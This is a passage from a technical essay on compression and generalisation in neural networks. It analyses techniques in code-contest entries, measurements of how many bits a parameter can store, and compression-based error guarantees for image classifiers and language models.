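Paudel and Sheshappanavar collected all 2,037 submissions to the contest's code repository and searched their descriptions for 84 techniques. They removed duplicates, entries without a score and entries whose scores seemed implausibly good, which left 1,430. The best verified score fell from 1.224 to 1.12 in the first five days, to 1.064 over the next month and to 1.058 in the last week.

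Entries that used GPTQ scored 0.155 lower on average than entries that didn't, and entries that used Brotli scored 0.149 lower. These gains are mostly an effect of timing, because almost every good late entry used both techniques and the entries without them were mainly early and weak. Changing the lossless compressor can't directly lower the score by 0.149, since it leaves the predictions unchanged.

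They then repeated the comparison among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. The apparent gains from GPTQ, Brotli, depth recurrence and the common forms of test-time training all disappeared or became slightly negative. These techniques no longer separated the best entries from the rest, but this doesn't show that they were useless, because nearly all strong entries relied on several of them.

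One technique, n-gram backoff, kept a large advantage. It falls back on shorter contexts when a long one is new, and strong entries that used it scored 0.080 better on average than those that didn't. Paudel and Sheshappanavar take this as evidence that it helps even a competitive model. But all 429 entries scored below 1.10, so those with n-gram backoff must have averaged below 1.02, while the best verified score was 1.058. So the advantage depends on scores that OpenAI had not verified. N-gram counts may well help, but we can't determine from these entries by how much.

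### The full message

The contest's score covers only the second part of the message. To get the total, we need the length of the test text, which is about 151 million bytes according to entrants' logs.

| | Starting model | Best by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | 15.9 MB | 16.0 MB |
| Encoded text | 23.1 MB | 20.0 MB |
| Total | 39.0 MB | 36.0 MB |
| Total bits per byte | 2.07 | 1.90 |
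| Multiple of the uniform code | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The score fell by 13.6%, but the total fell by only 8%, because the file with the weights stayed the same size.

In the last row, the better model has the worse ratio, which shows another problem with the uniform code for text. Many later entries used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which cover about 3.7 bytes each, compared with 2.4 for the original vocabulary. The larger vocabulary shrinks the uniform code for the same text from 79 to 66 MB, so this baseline improves more than the message does.

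Ordinary compression is a better test, but a good figure for this text is hard to find. Hugging Face hosts the documents in a compressed table format that takes 66.9 MB, almost twice the best entry's total of 36 MB. That format is probably designed more for fast access than for small size, and stronger compression programs might beat 36 MB. On the first 100 MB of the Wikipedia file, cmix achieves about 1.2 bits per byte including its decoder, although Wikipedia's repetitive markup makes that file easier to compress than web pages.

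The contest also gave entrants no reason to minimise the total, and they used nearly all of the 16 MB allowed. For a text of this length, each megabyte of weights is worth sending only if it lowers the score by at least 0.053. A model half the size would give a shorter message if it scored below 1.48, and the starting model scored far lower than that at full size. Alice could shorten the message further by training on the text she wants to send. A two-part code allows this, but the contest ruled it out because it was meant to measure prediction of new text.

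### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much information a language model can store by training it on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, and their entropy is known exactly. If the trained model can encode them in fewer bits than that, the weights must store the difference. They trained models on larger and larger sets of random tokens until this difference stopped growing.

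Models with 16-bit weights stored 3.5 bits per parameter on average, and those with 32-bit weights stored 3.8. Doubling the precision therefore increased the amount stored by only 9%. At 16-bit precision, the amount ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, depending on the shape of the network.

Other experiments give lower numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that they stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with parameters rounded to 8 bits, counting only facts the model can also use in other tasks. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 Gbits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate a model's knowledge to its parameter count, even when the developer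 keeps that count secret.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. All such measurements are lower limits on capacity, since a model might store more with better training. The experimenters also didn't pick the point in training at which each model stored the most, which may partly explain why their figure is lower.

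If a model has stored 3.5 bits of random data per parameter, no code can encode the model in fewer bits per parameter on average without losing some of that data. Language models trained on ordinary text can have much shorter codes. The requential code, for example, uses about 1 bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues point out that modern models usually train on too little data to fill their parameters.

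Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they reach capacity. As the text grows further, they memorise less of each passage and rely more on general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 Gbits. Its 15 trillion training tokens would take about 49,000 Gbits to encode at Llama-3.2-1B's loss, so it could memorise at most 0.06% of what remains unpredictable in its training text.

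## What short codes prove about generalisation

Memorised labels take up bits in a network's weights, so a short code limits how much the network can have memorised. Statisticians use this to prove that a network with few training errors and a short enough code will probably make few errors on new examples too.

### The simplest guarantee

Suppose we pick a network before seeing any data, and its true error rate is R. If we test it on n independent examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that its error rate on them is at least t below R is at most e^(−2nt²).

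Training breaks this argument, because it picks the network after seeing the examples, and among many networks a few will look good by luck. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every network Alice could send. We choose a total failure probability δ, such as 0.05, and allow a network with an L-bit codeword to fail with probability δ · 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ · 2^(−L) and solving for t gives

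error on new data ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for all the networks at once, including the one that training finds. L is the length of the code for the parameters alone. The bound doesn't depend on how Alice found the network, so she can search for as long as she likes.

### Where the guarantee runs out

If the network makes no training errors, the square root reaches 1 when L is 2n/ln 2, or about 2.9n bits. Above that length, the formula no longer rules out a network that is always wrong on new data. A uniform code for the labels of ten classes takes only slightly more, 3.3n bits. For MNIST, the two lengths are 173 and 199 kbits.

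Deep Compression's LeNet-300-100 takes 216 kbits, which gives a penalty of 1.12. This makes the guarantee vacuous, meaning no better than guessing, although the network's test error is only 1.58%. MIRACLE's smallest MNIST network takes 12 kbits, which gives a penalty of 0.26. If its training error is about 1%, we can guarantee an error of at most 27% on new digits, compared with its test error of 0.96%.

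The match with the uniform code becomes exact if we replace Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when errors are rare. A network with true error R gets all n examples right with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ · 2^(−L) gives, for a network with no training errors,

error on new data ≤ 1 − 2^(−(L + log₂(1/δ))/n).

Guessing among K classes has an error rate of 1 − 1/K. The guarantee beats guessing if L + log₂(1/δ) is less than n log₂ K, the length of the uniform code. So, apart from the few bits for δ, a network that fits its labels perfectly gets a guarantee better than guessing exactly when its compression ratio is below 1.

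### Guarantees for image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues proved the first non-vacuous guarantees for ImageNet networks. The simple formula would have given a vacuous bound for their compressed MobileNet, because its training error of 35% and the penalty of 0.88 from its effective size of 350 KiB add up to more than 1. They instead used a sharper PAC-Bayes inequality, which covers networks drawn at random from a distribution. Its penalty depends on the KL divergence of that distribution from a prior, as in bits-back coding.

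With 95% confidence, the noisy MobileNet's first guess is wrong on at most 96.5% of new images, and its top five guesses all miss on at most 89%. Random guessing would give 99.9% and 99.5%. For SqueezeNet, simply inserting the published file size gives a bound of 98.6%. These bounds are far above the networks' real error rates, but earlier methods could give no guarantee for ImageNet.

Lotfi and colleagues got much lower limits with rounded random subspaces. Their results table also lists the limits from Zhou and colleagues' method. Each figure below is an upper limit on the error rate on new images, with 95% confidence.

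| Dataset | Pruning and rounding | Rounded subspace | Subspace with a pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on another dataset: photographs of house numbers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 for FashionMNIST, and ImageNet for the two CIFAR datasets.

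Pretraining lowered the CIFAR-10 limit by 23 points but hardly shortened the code. Training error, calculated from the limits, must have fallen from about 32% to about 14%, so most of the improvement came from a better fit to the training data.

### Guarantees for language models

Text doesn't fit the simple formula, because each token depends on the ones before it. Whole documents are closer to independent, but a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, therefore kept the training text as context and asked how well the model would do if each next token were drawn again. The log loss also has no upper limit, so they mixed a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions. In nats per token, their guarantee is

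expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding.

C is the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term for the failure probability. V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. If C is small, the first penalty shrinks in proportion to C, whereas the penalty in the simple formula shrinks only with the square root of C.

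In one worked example with 3-bit weights, 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the penalties add up to about 1.8 nats. Adding a training loss of about 2 nats gives an upper limit on the loss of 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. By the same formula, even 16-bit weights would give a limit of about 9.3 nats, so a language model with this much data has a non-vacuous guarantee without any compression.

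They evaluated the formula on Pythia models, using checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and rounding the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ. The limit fell as the models grew from 70 million parameters into the billions. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it didn't round properly. They suspect the drop in its learning rate caused the problem, which would fit Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results.

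The largest penalty, C ln V, didn't shrink with model size, because C is fixed when every model has 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter. The improvement came from the training loss, the rounding loss and Σ. Finzi and colleagues also estimated codelengths from the area under the loss curve. These estimates grew only roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, which would make C fall, but they don't correspond to a valid code.

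Qiu and colleagues obtained a valid guarantee by putting the requential codelength into the same formula. They compared it with the guarantee from 4-bit weights, again assuming lossless rounding. At 20 tokens per parameter, the requential guarantee was better, and it tightened as the models grew. For the character-level model of web text, the penalties fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. For ordinary tokens, the formula gives about 0.7 nats at 1 bit per parameter and 2.1 at 4 bits.

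The difference is larger when the amount of text is fixed. A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 billion training tokens has a C of 1.39 at 4 bits per weight, so its guarantee is vacuous. With the requential code, larger models got better guarantees from the same text. On the character data, the limit fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalties rose faster, so the guarantee was best after about one pass. They interpreted this as a prediction of overfitting. But the requential code can only grow during training, so with a fixed amount of text the penalty has to rise whether or not the model is memorising anything. A rise in the upper limit on the loss on new text also doesn't prove that the loss itself rises.

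For reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues encoded only a tiny update to a 4-billion-parameter model. A language model's answers are random, so the researchers treated the random numbers used to generate each answer as part of the example. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the updated model's.

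### Which network the guarantee covers

The formula covers only the network that Bob decodes. If Alice compresses a network but uses the original, she has no guarantee for the original. Requential coding has the same limitation because it encodes the student, not the teacher.

*Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) converted generalisation guarantees for compressed networks into guarantees for the original networks. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) did the same for an influential set of results from 2018. But according to *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026), the 2019 result contains constants that nobody can compute.

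Bazinet and colleagues use a simpler argument. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the compressed one is wrong too or the two disagree. So

error of original ≤ error of compressed network + rate of disagreement.

Measuring the disagreement takes fresh images but no labels. All the figures in the table are percentages, and the limits hold with 99% confidence.

| Dataset | Limit for compressed network | Limit for original | Test error of original |
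|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.45 | 3.45 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.15 | 35.06 | 5.84 |

The compressed networks have codes of only 30 to 40 bytes because Bazinet and colleagues first trained them on 20% of the MNIST training data or half of the CIFAR-10 data, then encoded only the later changes. On CIFAR-10, those changes hardly improved the network. Bazinet and colleagues got their best limits, 1.79% and 17.36%, by training the second network on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, without using a codelength.

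The argument also works for rounding. Bazinet and colleagues rounded two language models that classify Amazon reviews to 4 bits and showed that the rounded and original versions disagree on at most about 2% of new reviews, so rounding raised the true error by at most about 2 percentage points. Both versions were still too large for a useful compression guarantee.

### Long codes and good generalisation

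A long code doesn't show that a network generalises badly. LeNet-300-100 is a counterexample, and Lotfi and colleagues claim nothing in this direction.

A code may be long because it wastes bits. Noise-based guarantees remove some of this waste through the bits-back saving, which is why MobileNet counted as 350 KiB instead of 452, but they cover the average of many noisy networks instead of one fixed network. Noise alone is also not enough for a tight limit on error. The best earlier noise-based limits in Lotfi and colleagues' comparison were 21.7% for MNIST and about 90% for CIFAR-10, where random guessing also gives 90% error.

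In other cases, an accurate network may need a long code, however good the coding method. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, constructed prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of that information can be irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) describes a case with only one relevant example. The learner must store a number of bits proportional to the example's length, presumably because one example can't show which of its features matter.

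The link between overfitting and long codes is firmer. Zhou and colleagues proved that networks which do much better on training data than on new data can't all have short codes, because the weights of such a network must contain information about which examples it trained on. They also trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Removing half of the weights barely reduced training accuracy in any version, even the one with completely random labels. With heavier pruning, accuracy fell faster in the versions with more random labels. Being able to remove half of a network's weights is therefore little evidence of whether it has memorised its labels.

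### Fixing the code before seeing the data

The proof assigns each codeword a failure probability before the data arrive. If Alice designed the code afterwards, she could give her trained network a one-bit codeword, and the proof would seem to guarantee that the network generalises however much it had memorised.

A researcher can use part of the data to design the code, and the guarantee still holds if she leaves that part out of the sample size n. For example, she can train a network on 80% of the labels, encode only later changes to it, and calculate the guarantee from the remaining 20%. Lotfi and colleagues used such data-dependent codes to lower their upper limits on error to 1.4% for MNIST, 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet.

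The best of these codes made no changes after the first stage, so L was almost zero and the calculation was an ordinary test on held-back labels. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that such guarantees are valid but don't explain anything about the first stage, where all the learning took place. Alice also couldn't use these codes to send her labels, because Bob doesn't have the network from the first stage.

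Pretrained networks raise the same problem. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers the update but doesn't explain how the base model learned. It also fails if the base model had already trained on the problems in their training set.

These guarantees also require new examples to come from the same source as the training data, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't hold when the subject changes. For unfamiliar tasks, a longer code may even be a sign of better performance. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues found that models that had extracted more structure from their training data tended to do better on tasks unlike it, although they say this isn't guaranteed for any particular task.

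### Guaranteeing and explaining

Compression bounds give much weaker guarantees than a test set does. With 10,000 fresh test images, L is zero and the penalty is 1.2 points at 95% confidence, whereas Lotfi and colleagues' limit for CIFAR-10 is 58.2%. Researchers pursue compression bounds mostly because they hope to explain why networks with millions of weights generalise, which a test result can't do.

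Lotfi and colleagues supported the explanation by changing the data and checking whether the guarantee changed as it should. On normal CIFAR-10 photographs, a convolutional network had a shorter code and a better guarantee than a fully connected one with the same number of weights. When they scrambled the pixels, the convolutional network lost its advantage and did worse. A network with built-in rotational symmetry had a better guarantee on rotated digits but not on upright ones. With shuffled labels, the guarantee was vacuous for every network, though this already followed from the counting argument.

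They also compared training on small random batches with training on the whole dataset at each step. The limits were almost the same, at 11.6% and 11.2% for MNIST. These guarantees don't depend on the randomness of small batches, which some researchers credit for good generalisation.

Their explanation does not account for the effect of network size. Larger networks often generalise better, but the guarantees got worse once the number of weights rose much above the number of images. With requential codes, larger models got tighter guarantees from the same text, which suggests that the earlier guarantees worsened because of the code rather than the networks.

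A short code also doesn't explain why training found a network that has one. Lotfi and colleagues kept their networks simple by training them inside a small subspace. Such networks can fit the data fairly well, but ordinary training might reach good networks of a different kind. The method of Qiu and colleagues is closer to ordinary training, because their students follow teachers that train on real data with all their weights. Even so, as Finzi and colleagues wrote of their own estimate in 2025, a loss curve can show that a model's complexity is low without explaining why.
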